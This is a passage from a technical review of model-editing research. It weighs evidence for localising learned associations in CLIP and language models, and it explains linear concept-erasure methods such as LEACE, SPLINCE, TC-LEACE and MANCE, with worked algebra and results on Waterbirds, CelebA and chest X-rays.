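Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case in which evidence for a location looked very good but later proved unreliable. They started from an existing method for making a language model more truthful, which uses probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separate truthful answers from false ones. The method then adds the average difference between the two kinds of output to each head.

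With this simple edit, the 16 chosen heads did far better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then used pairs of truthful and false answers to train the best edit they could find for a given set of heads. The trained edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. In many cases, a trained edit also worked that well at the same random heads that had looked useless with the simple edit. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five worked equally well, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

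They attribute this to the simple edit and the search both using statistics of the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the estimated direction is mostly noise, so adding it does little. Such a head is a poor place for this edit, but other edits might still work there.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports more favourable evidence for tracing. It studies language models that start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token, as in ordinary language models, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. The match was not exact, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

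They also found that an edit can fail even when it is made at the right location. Edits worked for one-token answers but often failed for longer ones, because they had been fitted only to a fully masked answer and not to the partly completed answers the model processes later. Training the edits on partly completed answers as well restored much of the performance. Image generators that remove noise in steps may have a similar problem if an edit is fitted at only one noise level.

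In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to choose which layers to edit in chat models that read images. They counted correct answers to questions whose answers follow from an edited fact, and unchanged answers to unrelated questions about the same image.

| Layers edited | Related questions correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
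|---|---|---|
| Last three | 70.90% | 19.83% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 75.01% | 17.43% |
| Chosen separately for each input | 76.25% | 19.66% |

Tracing improved the edit's carry-over to related questions by about 4 points but preserved slightly fewer unrelated answers. With each of the three choices, the edit changed about 80% of the unrelated answers. The paper did not compare against random layers, so the gain may only mean that the last three layers are a bad choice. It is also unclear which model was tested, because the paper labels it Gemma3 but one row matches the results it reports elsewhere for InternVL3.5.

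The per-input method is fast because it avoids tracing. Gu and colleagues run the model once and measure how much each MLP in the second half of the network raises the log-probability of the desired new answer. This may be a sensible way to choose where to write the new answer, but it doesn't locate the old answer.

The best location for an edit may also depend on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) copied activations between runs of three chat models. In all three, visual information took two coexisting routes, and the dominant route depended on the task and the data. In one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, copying three neighbouring layers instead of one gave the same pattern, so the result wasn't just caused by copying too few layers at a time. An edit that blocks the route used for naming birds might therefore still let the background influence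 answers to other kinds of question.

### Why the CLIP results need not conflict

In CLIP, ablating the located heads reduced bias more than ablating random heads did. This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, but the two kinds of study measure different things. When an editor replaces a head's direct contribution c(I) with its average c̄, the score for "waterbird" over "landbird" changes by

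⟨c̄ − c(I), w − l⟩

before CLIP rescales the embedding. The search in Locate-Then-Correct ranks heads by ⟨c(I), w − l⟩, which is nearly the same quantity. A head that pushes strongly toward the wrong class will almost inevitably change the score when its contribution is removed. For the CLIP edits, then, the search largely predicts the result by arithmetic, because the edit acts on the same activations whose direct effect the search measured.

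Causal tracing and ROME are not so closely connected, because tracing restores activations and measures their effect on the old answer, while ROME rewrites weights to produce a new one. The CLIP studies also compare located heads with random ones, which is an easier test than predicting the best layer to edit for each fact.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The CLIP studies give good evidence that some heads directly shift the answer in an unwanted direction, but they don't show that those heads' weights store the association. A head may be copying a combination of bird and background that earlier layers computed.

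Wang and Veitch's result suggests a stricter test for CLIP, which is to compare the best possible trained edit at random heads with the best possible trained edit at the located heads. Yeo and colleagues applied only their fixed procedure to random heads, and Yasser and colleagues only ablated them. If trained edits worked just as well at random heads, the located heads would still be convenient because ablating them needs no training, but their location would be little evidence of where CLIP stores the link.

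### How a localisation can mislead

An ablation can miss an important component if another one takes over. Suppose a head pushes the duck's score toward "landbird" by 0.04, and a later head starts contributing 0.03 in the same direction once the first is removed. The score changes by only 0.01, so the first head looks unimportant. The CLIP ablations described earlier can't reveal this because they change a head's contribution only in the final sum, which leaves the later heads' outputs unchanged. An editor who plans to change the head's weights should therefore rerun the whole network with the edited weights. If the score changes much less than it does when only the final sum is altered, later components may be compensating.

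It also helps to ablate suspected components together, not just one at a time. If two heads can replace each other, ablating either one does little, but ablating both has a large effect. The four gender heads that Yasser and colleagues found for doctors show no sign of this. Ablated separately, three of them lower Cramér's V by 0.162, 0.044 and 0.043, and the fourth raises it by 0.003, for a net fall of 0.246. Ablating all four together lowers it by 0.187. This is only a rough check, because V isn't strictly additive.

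A different problem arises when an intervention creates activations that the model never produces on its own. Makelov and colleagues (2023), whose work Wang and Veitch summarise, showed that copying only part of an activation can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for water and 0 for land, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every photograph, but raising it would make the model answer "waterbird". A water photograph therefore gives (1, 0) and a land photograph gives (0, 0).

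An editor now copies only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The water photograph's component along that direction is 1/√2, so the land photograph's activation becomes

(0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The answer changes to "waterbird", which wrongly suggests that water affects the bird along the diagonal. The coordinate that carries the background has no effect on the answer, and the coordinate that does have an effect never varies in natural images, so copying the whole activation (1, 0) would have changed nothing. An editor can catch this error by copying whole activations from real photographs and checking whether the altered values fall within the range that natural images produce. Mean ablation can also mislead, because the average may be a value the head never outputs, such as 0 for a head that always outputs either +0.04 or −0.04.

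Choosing components by the same score that is later used as evidence can also exaggerate the result. In the threshold search by Yasser and colleagues, luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect. They found that V fell by 0.019, while a rough calculation suggests that the luckiest of 2,400 independent draws would lower it by about 0.007, if the draws varied as much as their ten random sets. However, ten sets give only a crude estimate of the spread, and settings that selected more heads would vary more. A test on fresh images would be better evidence than this calculation.

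Finally, a head may carry several attributes. Ablating the three age heads of Yasser and colleagues barely changed V for age but lowered V for gender by 0.015, mostly because one of those heads is also the dominant head for gender. The label "age heads" was therefore wrong, and an editor would have judged the ablation a success by measuring only gender, or almost without effect by measuring only age.

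### Evidence to want before an edit

This report derives the five requirements below from these problems and tests. Researchers have not agreed on them as a standard. The examples use the link between birds and backgrounds, but the same tests would apply to the link between gender and occupations.

| Requirement | Experiment | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and restoration both work | Ablate the part for birds on unusual backgrounds. Separately, copy its output from a bird on water into a run with the same bird on land. | Ablation doesn't reduce the background's effect, or copying doesn't move the answer toward "waterbird". |
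| The dependence falls and both concepts remain recognisable | Measure V within each class of bird, then test birds and backgrounds as separate tasks. | V falls, but the model gets worse at naming birds or backgrounds. |
| Matched random parts do nothing | Apply the same edit to many random sets with the same number of parts from the same layers, and give them the same amount of tuning. | The located part does no better than the best random sets. |
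| The location holds elsewhere | Repeat the search with new prompts, another dataset and other saved versions of the model. | The search finds different parts, or the same parts no longer matter. |
| Editing there beats editing elsewhere | Train the best edit at each of several places and compare both success and damage. | Another place gives the same decorrelation with no more damage. |

A location that fails the restoration test may still be useful. Several heads may have to act together to change the answer, so copying only one of them could have no effect even though removing it helps. In that case, the located part is incomplete, and the editor should test larger groups of heads.

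The number of random sets also matters, because located heads that are no different from random ones still have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten random sets. With 99 random sets, the chance falls to 1 in 100. The "do nothing" requirement applies to a fixed edit such as ablation. Comparing trained edits is a separate requirement because a trained edit may well succeed even at random parts.

To test a fine-tuned version of the model, an editor can ablate the same head as in the original, because fine-tuning does not change a head's position. Heads in separately trained models do not correspond by position, so head 5 in one may have the same function as head 9 in another. For these models, the editor should repeat the whole search and check whether it again finds a small group of heads with the same effect.

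The layer 10 head that Yeo and colleagues found in the base model passes the removal test, and removing it leaves both concepts recognisable. But they ran no restoration test and no control that ablated random heads alone. The search is also less stable in this model. A small share of the labelled images was enough to find good heads in the large model, but the base model needed many more, partly because one head in layer 11 contributed heavily to both right and wrong answers.

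Editing located heads worked clearly better than editing elsewhere in the huge model, but only slightly better in the large one. On Waterbirds, Locate-Then-Correct reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3% in the huge model, while Ortho-Cali, which does not edit any heads, reached 18.1%. In the large model, Locate-Then-Correct reached 74.6% and Ortho-Cali 73.3%.

For image generators, Zarei and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the blocks identified by localisation preserved unrelated content better than fine-tuning all blocks. The improvement may come from changing fewer blocks rather than from choosing those ones. A comparison with fine-tuning the same number of random blocks would show how much the location contributes.

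An editor who only wants a working edit doesn't have to meet all five requirements. They can reasonably try an edit at many places, as Park and Jo did, and keep the version that works best on new images. Localisation can shorten this search. All five requirements matter when someone claims to have found where the model stores an association, or expects an edit to hold up in untested situations.

### A test with a planted correlation

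None of these experiments can prove that a search found the right place in CLIP, because nobody knows where that is. A small model would make a better test, since researchers can decide what it learns.

Suppose they paste cut-out birds onto backgrounds to make two training sets of 100,000 images. Both contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and of water and land scenes. Only the pairing differs:

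| | Planted correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47,500 | 25,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Landbird on water | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Landbird on land | 47,500 | 25,000 |

All captions name the bird and half also name the background, so both models can learn both concepts. The researchers train a small CLIP on each set from the same starting weights, then repeat this with several other starting weights. They then check on balanced test images that the background changes the answers for birds only in the models with the planted correlation.

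Next, someone who doesn't know which model is which runs the localisation method on all of them. The method should find parts that affect the link in the models with the correlation, and nothing better than random parts in the others. If it finds equally convincing "spurious heads" in both groups, it is probably detecting backgrounds in general. A method that always returns its highest-ranked heads could also fail this way, because it returns heads even when no link exists.

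Training a model on correlated images can test whether a localisation method detects the resulting link, but not whether it finds the right weights, because training could have put the link anywhere. A stricter test fixes the location in advance. Researchers take a model trained on uncorrelated images and continue training a copy on correlated ones, allowing only one head's weights to change. If the copy develops the link, the changed weights must be responsible, because everything else is identical to the original model, which lacks the link. Restoring the old weights removes the link exactly. To control for the effects of extra training, researchers train the same head in a second copy on more uncorrelated images.

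With 16 heads in the model, random guessing would pick the right one about 6% of the time. If the researchers planted the link in 20 models, guessing would find the right head in five or more of them less than 1% of the time. A wrong answer could still be informative, because a method that picks a later head that only passes on the planted head's output has found part of the route, though not the weights that hold the association.

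The same models can test the edit itself. The edited model should respond to backgrounds about as little as the uncorrelated copy does, and name birds and backgrounds about as well. The researchers can therefore measure damage from the edit against that copy as well as against the biased model.

A method that can't find a planted link among 16 heads is unlikely to find a natural one among 384. But finding the planted link would not guarantee that the method works on CLIP, which learned many overlapping associations. Planting the link in four heads, then in every layer, would at least show how quickly the method fails as the association spreads out.

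## Removing a correlation from embeddings with linear edits

An editor can weaken a link, such as the one between ducks and water, without knowing which heads or layers produce it. This is possible because CLIP chooses between captions using only one vector from the image encoder, the image embedding. A linear edit multiplies this vector, or the caption vectors, by a fixed matrix. The edit takes little compute and is easy to undo, and an editor can work out what it can and can't achieve with simple algebra.

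### Directions described in words

Early edits of this kind needed no images. Chuang and colleagues (2023) described the unwanted attribute in captions and removed the resulting directions from CLIP's text embeddings. For Waterbirds, an editor could embed "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background" and scale the difference to length 1. Call this vector v. The matrix

P₀ = I − vvᵀ

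removes the component along v from any vector. After the edit, the "waterbird" and "landbird" captions no longer differ along v, so nothing an image contains along v can affect the choice between them.

One difference between two captions is a crude estimate, because it also picks up accidents of wording. Chuang and colleagues therefore added a calibration step. It uses a set S of caption pairs that should become identical after the edit, such as "a waterbird on water" and "a waterbird on land", and looks for the matrix P that minimises

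‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖P tᵢ − P tⱼ‖²

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the embeddings of a pair and λ sets how much the pairs count. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

P = P₀ ( I + (λ/|S|) Σ (tᵢ − tⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ)ᵀ )⁻¹

RoboShot, a method from the same year, edits the image embeddings instead. It asks a language model which features are harmful or useful for a task, then removes the directions for the harmful features and amplifies those for the useful ones.

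The main weakness of both methods is that a direction described in words may not be the direction along which backgrounds vary in image embeddings. If the two are 45 degrees apart, projecting out the text direction leaves 71% of the length of the image direction. Results have been uneven. In Yeo and colleagues' Waterbirds tests, the calibrated projection (Ortho-Cali) helped the large CLIP model but made the huge one much worse.

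### LEACE

Measuring the direction on images avoids this mismatch but requires images labelled with the attribute. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the standard method, least-squares concept erasure. Let x be an image's embedding, and let z be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. The goal is linear guardedness, which for a yes-or-no concept means that the two groups have the same mean embedding. The paper proves that this is also equivalent to zero covariance between z and every coordinate of x.

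If two groups of embeddings have the same mean, a linear predictor trained with a convex loss can't predict an embedding's group any better than a constant can. Replacing every embedding with its group's mean never raises such a predictor's average loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all the embeddings identical, so the predictor gives the same output for every image.

A linear edit achieves this whenever its matrix sends the covariance vector Cov(x, z) to zero. Many matrices do. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance:

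r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean embedding, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the direction W Cov(x, z). LEACE whitens the embedding, isolates the component that correlates with z, converts that component back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the original embedding.

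For a yes-or-no concept there is a more intuitive form. Let c = Cov(x, z), let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and let ẑ = cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which is the best linear guess of z up to a constant. Then

r(x) = x − c ẑ / Var(ẑ)

LEACE predicts the background from the embedding, estimates how much each coordinate tends to rise with that prediction, and subtracts that amount. New images don't need background labels because the formula uses the predicted background.

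### What the guarantee leaves open

Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction under the convex losses used in training, but a linear threshold can still be more accurate than chance. The common summary "no linear classifier can recover it" is therefore slightly too strong. Suppose that in some coordinate every land photograph has the value 0, while half the water photographs have −1 and half have +1. Both means are 0, so the background label z is linearly guarded, and a fully trained logistic classifier outputs a constant. Yet the rule "water if the value is above 0.5" is right for 75% of images when the two backgrounds are equally common. A nonlinear rule that uses the absolute value is right every time.

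He and colleagues measured how much a nonlinear classifier can recover in practice. They used CelebA, where each face has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, and erased one attribute at a time from the embeddings of CLIP and three other image encoders. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new faces, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, which shows that the embeddings still contained the attribute in a form that linear classifiers could hardly use.

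This may matter less for zero-shot CLIP than for a trained network, since choosing between two captions is a linear operation. But when CLIP ranks images for a search, it divides each embedding by its length before ranking, and group means that were equal before this division may differ after it.

### SPLINCE and a worked example

LEACE takes no account of what the embeddings are for, so it may remove information about birds along with the background. Holstege and colleagues add a condition to prevent this. Their method is now called SPLINCE. An early version of the paper calls it SPLICE, which is easy to confuse with SpLiCE, an unrelated method for splitting embeddings into words. If y is the task label, SPLINCE chooses the matrix P that changes the embeddings least while satisfying

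P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

A small example shows what this can and can't preserve. Let y and z have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let the embedding be x = (y, z). The task is to remove z.

| Edit | Result | Covariance of first coordinate with z | Its correlation with y | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the second coordinate | (y, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
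| LEACE | (y − 0.5z, 0) | 0 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| SPLINCE | (4/3, 2/3) × (y − 0.5z) | 0 | 0.87 | 1.67 |

Deleting the second coordinate doesn't achieve linear guardedness, because the first coordinate, y, still predicts z. LEACE also subtracts 0.5z from the first coordinate, leaving y − 0.5z. This remainder has variance 0.75 and covariance 0.75 with y, so its correlation with y is 0.75/√0.75 ≈ 0.87.

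SPLINCE restores the original covariances with y, 1 and 0.5, by multiplying the same remainder by 4/3 and 2/3. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change its correlations, so SPLINCE recovers none of the lost information about y.

If y and z have correlation ρ, any score that is uncorrelated with z has a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with y, no matter which edit produced it. Removing all linear trace of z therefore loses part of y whenever the two are correlated, and the loss grows quickly as the correlation strengthens. At ρ = 0.9, the limit is 0.44.

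Holstege and colleagues prove a related result for embeddings of any size. A new linear classifier trained without regularisation on the edited embeddings makes the same predictions whether the edit was LEACE or SPLINCE. Both edits delete the same direction, and an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other, so training can compensate for the difference. SPLINCE can still help when the classifier is trained with regularisation or not retrained at all, as in zero-shot CLIP, where the captions act as a fixed classifier.

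Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, give an example of linear edits lowering accuracy on Waterbirds. They used features from ResNet-50, an ordinary image network trained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.54% with the unedited features to 13.71% after either LEACE or SPLINCE.

The loss need not be inevitable, because the limit above applies to correlation and not to accuracy. Let y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, let z be +1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose that half the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each class has its usual background. Then ρ = 0.9, and LEACE leaves y − 0.9z:

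| Group | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 |

Every score still has the right sign, so without noise the classifier would make no mistakes. But birds on their usual backgrounds, which were easy to classify before LEACE, now have such small margins that a little noise is enough to misclassify them. Birds on unusual backgrounds, which were the hard groups, are now easy to classify. In the actual training set, fewer than a quarter of the birds are waterbirds, so a classifier would tend to label uncertain cases as landbirds, which could explain an accuracy as low as 13.71%.

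Pont and Garth found that they could prevent most of the damage by training a transformation of the features before the erasure, so that erasing the background would remove less information about the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose to 74.45% with LEACE and 74.17% with SPLINCE, a big improvement over the unedited features. However, the transformation needs labels for both bird and background, and the result may not carry over to CLIP.

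### Equal overall or equal within each class

Decorrelation requires the "waterbird" score to stay the same across backgrounds for a given kind of bird. LEACE instead makes the average score equal for water and land photographs. If most birds over water are waterbirds, a good classifier should give water photographs a higher average score. LEACE removes that difference, so it has to penalise waterbirds on water, as the table above shows.

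He and colleagues therefore change the target. Their method, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, measures the covariance between embedding and attribute separately in each class:

c₁ = Cov(x, z | waterbird) and c₀ = Cov(x, z | landbird)

It then uses the LEACE formula with a projection Π onto the span of W c₁ and W c₀. After the edit, the mean embedding of waterbirds is the same on water as on land, and the same holds for landbirds. Both labels are needed to fit the edit, but it can be applied to unlabeled images.

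In the worked example, suppose that y and z each take the values +1 and −1 equally often. TC-LEACE turns (y, z) into (y, 0.5y), keeping y intact and removing from z only what y doesn't predict. Deleting the second coordinate would also pass this test, because (y, 0) is constant within each class. The covariance of 0.5 that made this deletion fail the LEACE test reflects only how well the bird predicts the background.

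Overall, the covariance between embedding and attribute has two parts:

Cov(x, z) = (average of c₀ and c₁, weighted by class size) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where q is the share of waterbirds, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of waterbirds and landbirds that are on water, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean embeddings of the two classes. The last term points along the difference between the birds, and it is the part that LEACE should not be removing. It vanishes if the two classes have the same share of water backgrounds. An editor with enough images can arrange this by weighting the four groups equally before fitting LEACE.

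Even with balanced data, LEACE can miss a background effect that depends on the bird. If water shifts the embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds in opposite directions, c₀ and c₁ can each be large but average to zero, in which case LEACE does nothing. TC-LEACE removes both c₀ and c₁. The simple sum of bird and scene doesn't include this dependence.

### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested the two methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. The two are strongly correlated, as 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a pneumothorax. They wanted to protect privacy, since a tube reveals a patient's treatment. Classifiers are also known to use tubes as a shortcut to the diagnosis, much as CLIP uses water.

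The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. The last two rows measure how well a classifier given the diagnosis can find tubes among images with the same diagnosis. "Best classifier" means a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
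| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE removes about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE does, though neither removes all of it. TC-LEACE also avoids 76% of the loss in diagnostic performance that LEACE causes for linear classifiers. The neural network's performance drops little with either method, so most of the diagnostic information that LEACE hid from linear classifiers was still in the embeddings.

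The reversal predicted by the bird example also appears here. Before the edit, the linear classifier separated treated cases (pneumothorax with a tube) from images with neither at an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated cases at 0.886. After LEACE, these fell to 0.614 and 0.808, so treated cases became harder to separate than untreated ones. After TC-LEACE, they were 0.887 and 0.854.

Checking only whether tubes can be detected across the whole dataset is a misleading way to choose between LEACE and TC-LEACE, because the true diagnosis alone predicts tubes with a score of 0.886. Lower scores look better on this test, and TC-LEACE scores 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE because it preserves the diagnosis. An editor who relied on this test alone would have wrongly picked LEACE.

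A third method did worse than no editing. It uses each image's tube label to shift the embeddings so that images with and without tubes have the same mean, and the shift includes the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis. A neural network given the diagnosis detected tubes better from the edited embeddings than from the unedited ones, by 0.066 to 0.142 in AUROC depending on the encoder.

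The evidence from CelebA is weaker. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, fixed in advance, with four encoders. Over all pairs, TC-LEACE reduced the loss due to comparisons between images that differ in the erased attribute, from about 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. They had hypothesized this reduction before the experiment, but the hypothesis failed once they corrected for the number of tests. Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, so there was little to gain. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss for the most strongly correlated third of pairs. For the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one.

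The CelebA results do support a way to predict the cost of LEACE in advance. Let β be the difference in the share of task positives between images with and without the attribute. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that a classifier separates the two classes by Δ standard deviations. After LEACE, the AUROC for a positive image with the attribute against a negative one without it should be

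Φ( (1 − β) Δ / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the opposite combination, 1 − β becomes 1 + β. If the AUROC was 0.90 before and β is 0.5, the two values become 0.74 and 0.97. Predictions made from the unedited embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss across the pairs. On the X-rays, where the correlation was stronger, the formula overestimated the loss, at 0.146 against a measured 0.128.

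He and colleagues trained new classifiers on CLIP's features from before the projection into the space that images and captions share, but they did not test zero-shot classification. The X-ray result also rests on a single pair of attributes, with only about 100 images showing a tube but no pneumothorax to fit that part of the edit.

Even if TC-LEACE works in the shared space, applying it to every image would do more than decorrelate. Among ducks, it would remove the linear difference between a pond and a forest, and searches for "a duck on a pond" would suffer. The algebra suggests a gentler option. If the edit is r(x) = Mx + b, and w and l are the embeddings of the two bird captions, then

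⟨Mx + b, w − l⟩ = ⟨x, Mᵀ(w − l)⟩ + ⟨b, w − l⟩

An editor can therefore leave the images unedited, replace the difference between the two bird captions with Mᵀ(w − l), and add a constant. CLIP would give the same bird answers as with edited images, and the images would still match captions about ponds. This untested proposal combines Chuang and colleagues' caption editing with directions measured on images.

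### Splitting embeddings into named concepts

LEACE needs labelled examples of the attribute. Another group of methods splits each embedding into a sum of nameable parts, so that an editor can read the names, drop the unwanted parts, and add up the rest. SpLiCE does this with a fixed list of words. For an image embedding x and word embeddings tⱼ, it finds the weights aⱼ that minimise

‖x − Σⱼ aⱼ tⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

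The penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero, so each image gets a short description. A duck photograph might have nonzero weights on "duck", "pond" and "reeds", and the editor could set the weight on "pond" to zero. They would have to do the same for "lake", "marsh" and any other word that can stand in for "pond".

Rebuilding the embedding from words lowers accuracy even when no words are dropped. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced a base-sized CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 61.92% to 42.91%. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the model's top-ranked caption for an image was correct 36.43% of the time, down from 67.17%. This is probably because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so no combination of word vectors adds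 up to a typical image vector. Peirone and colleagues' own method, GRACE, learns one decomposition for all images and rotates the word vectors toward the image vectors, but it reached only 48.04% on ImageNet.

An editor who wants to remove "pond" could avoid most of this loss by subtracting only that word's contribution, aⱼtⱼ, from the original embedding. The edited embedding would keep everything the word list did not capture, though this might include more information about the pond.

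These decompositions may be more useful for finding unwanted correlations than for removing them. When Peirone and colleagues listed the concepts that GRACE most often assigned to ImageNet classes, "tokyo" came first for rickshaws, and "chile" and "indonesia" were near the top for volcanoes.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, learn the parts from the images instead of from a word list. They prove that a fixed list always leaves some error if it can't express the concepts that the embeddings actually contain. Their method has three steps:

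1. Use singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions that best reconstruct the embeddings.
2. Rotate these directions so that each image has large values on a few of them and values near zero on the rest, a technique known as Varimax.
3. Label each rotated direction with the text descriptions that score highest on it.

For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combined different birds with different backgrounds. If a direction's top descriptions shared a background but named various birds, they treated the direction as a background concept and set its coefficient to zero in every image.

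| Base CLIP on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background directions | 89.6% | 60.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points and average accuracy by 4.8. The middle row is a useful control because it shows that rebuilding alone accounts for only 0.9 points of the worst-group gain. Dropping an equal number of other directions for comparison would have shown how much of the gain depends on which directions are removed. The test data are also a concern, because Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, which is the size of the training set. If they tested on those images, the average mostly reflects birds on their usual backgrounds, and the smallest group contains only 56 photographs.

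The method helped less on two other datasets. For hair colour on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 7.0 to 7.5 points. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras and sorted into 182 classes, accuracy tripled from 6.23% to 18.8%. However, average recall per class was only 0.006, about what a model would get by predicting the same class for every photograph (1/182 ≈ 0.0055). The increase in accuracy may therefore mean only that CLIP predicted a common class more often.

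The paper's statistical guarantee doesn't cover the problem the edit is meant to solve. Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax finds the true concepts if the amounts of different concepts in an image are independent, but in a set of photographs where waterbirds mostly appear on water, the two concepts are correlated. The method also forces its directions to be at right angles. If the true directions for "waterbird" and "water" are closer together than that, dropping the background direction will either leave in some information about the background or remove some about the bird.

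### What linear edits assume about location

All these methods assume that the association appears in the final embedding as one or a few directions shared by every image, or at least by every image in a class. They assume nothing about which heads or layers added background information to the embedding, so an editor can use them even when attempts to localise the link have failed. For the same reason, a successful edit is not evidence of where CLIP computes the link.

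The same independence limits the edit's reach, because it leaves unchanged both the encoder's earlier layers and the patch vectors that chat models use. For language models, *LEACE* proposes applying the edit to every layer in turn, so that later layers can't use a linear trace of the concept left in earlier ones. In an image encoder, this would change the patch vectors too, but every later layer would then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

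## Keeping edits on the manifold of natural representations

A linear edit can move an embedding to a point where no real image's embedding lies. Suppose CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs lay on a circle of radius 1, with height showing how watery the background is and horizontal position showing how large the bird looks. An edit that deletes the height would move the embedding at the top, (0, 1), to the centre, (0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every natural embedding.

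A later layer may badly handle a representation that is off the manifold if it never received such an input in training, and this could harm other concepts. But leaving the manifold isn't always harmful. For example, when CLIP ranks captions for an image, adding a vector to the image embedding doesn't change the ranking if that vector has the same inner product with every caption embedding, no matter how far the image embedding moves.

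### The Manifold Constraint Hypothesis

Avitan and colleagues turn the concern into a testable claim, the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an edit that moves embeddings along the manifold preserves other concepts better than an edit that can move them in any direction, provided both have the same effect on the target concept. The effects have to match because a weaker edit would also do less damage.

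The circle shows that this need not be true. To make the background of the top photograph ambiguous without leaving the circle, an editor has to move its embedding to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which makes the bird look as large or as small as possible. The linear edit doesn't change the bird's apparent size. Whether staying on the manifold helps therefore depends on which concepts vary together along it.

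### One round of MANCE

To test the hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues built MANCE, short for manifold-aware concept erasure. It needs embeddings with labels for the concept to erase, and it repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a small neural network as a probe for the concept on the current embeddings. MANCE retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe may find traces that the old one missed.
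2. For each embedding, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited embeddings.
3. Subtract the neighbours' mean and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they vary most. These directions approximate the manifold near that point, and together they form its tangent space.
4. Compute the probe's gradient, the direction in which its prediction rises fastest, scale it to length 1 and project it onto the tangent space.
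5. Multiply each component by its singular value, so that directions with more local spread count for more, and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector û.
6. Move the embedding x to x − λ⟨x, û⟩û. Here λ is as large as possible without making the step longer than 10% of the average distance to the neighbours. It also has an upper limit of 64.

Suppose an embedding is (1, 2, 5) and its neighbours lie at an average distance of 1. The neighbours spread twice as far along the first coordinate as along the second, and hardly at all along the third, so the first two coordinates span the tangent space. Let the probe's unit gradient be (2/7, 3/7, 6/7). Projecting it onto the tangent space gives (2/7, 3/7, 0), weighting by spread gives (4/7, 3/7, 0), and scaling to unit length gives û = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The inner product ⟨x, û⟩ is 2 and the longest allowed step is 0.1, so λ = 0.1/2 = 0.05. Subtracting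 0.1û moves the embedding to (0.92, 1.94, 5).

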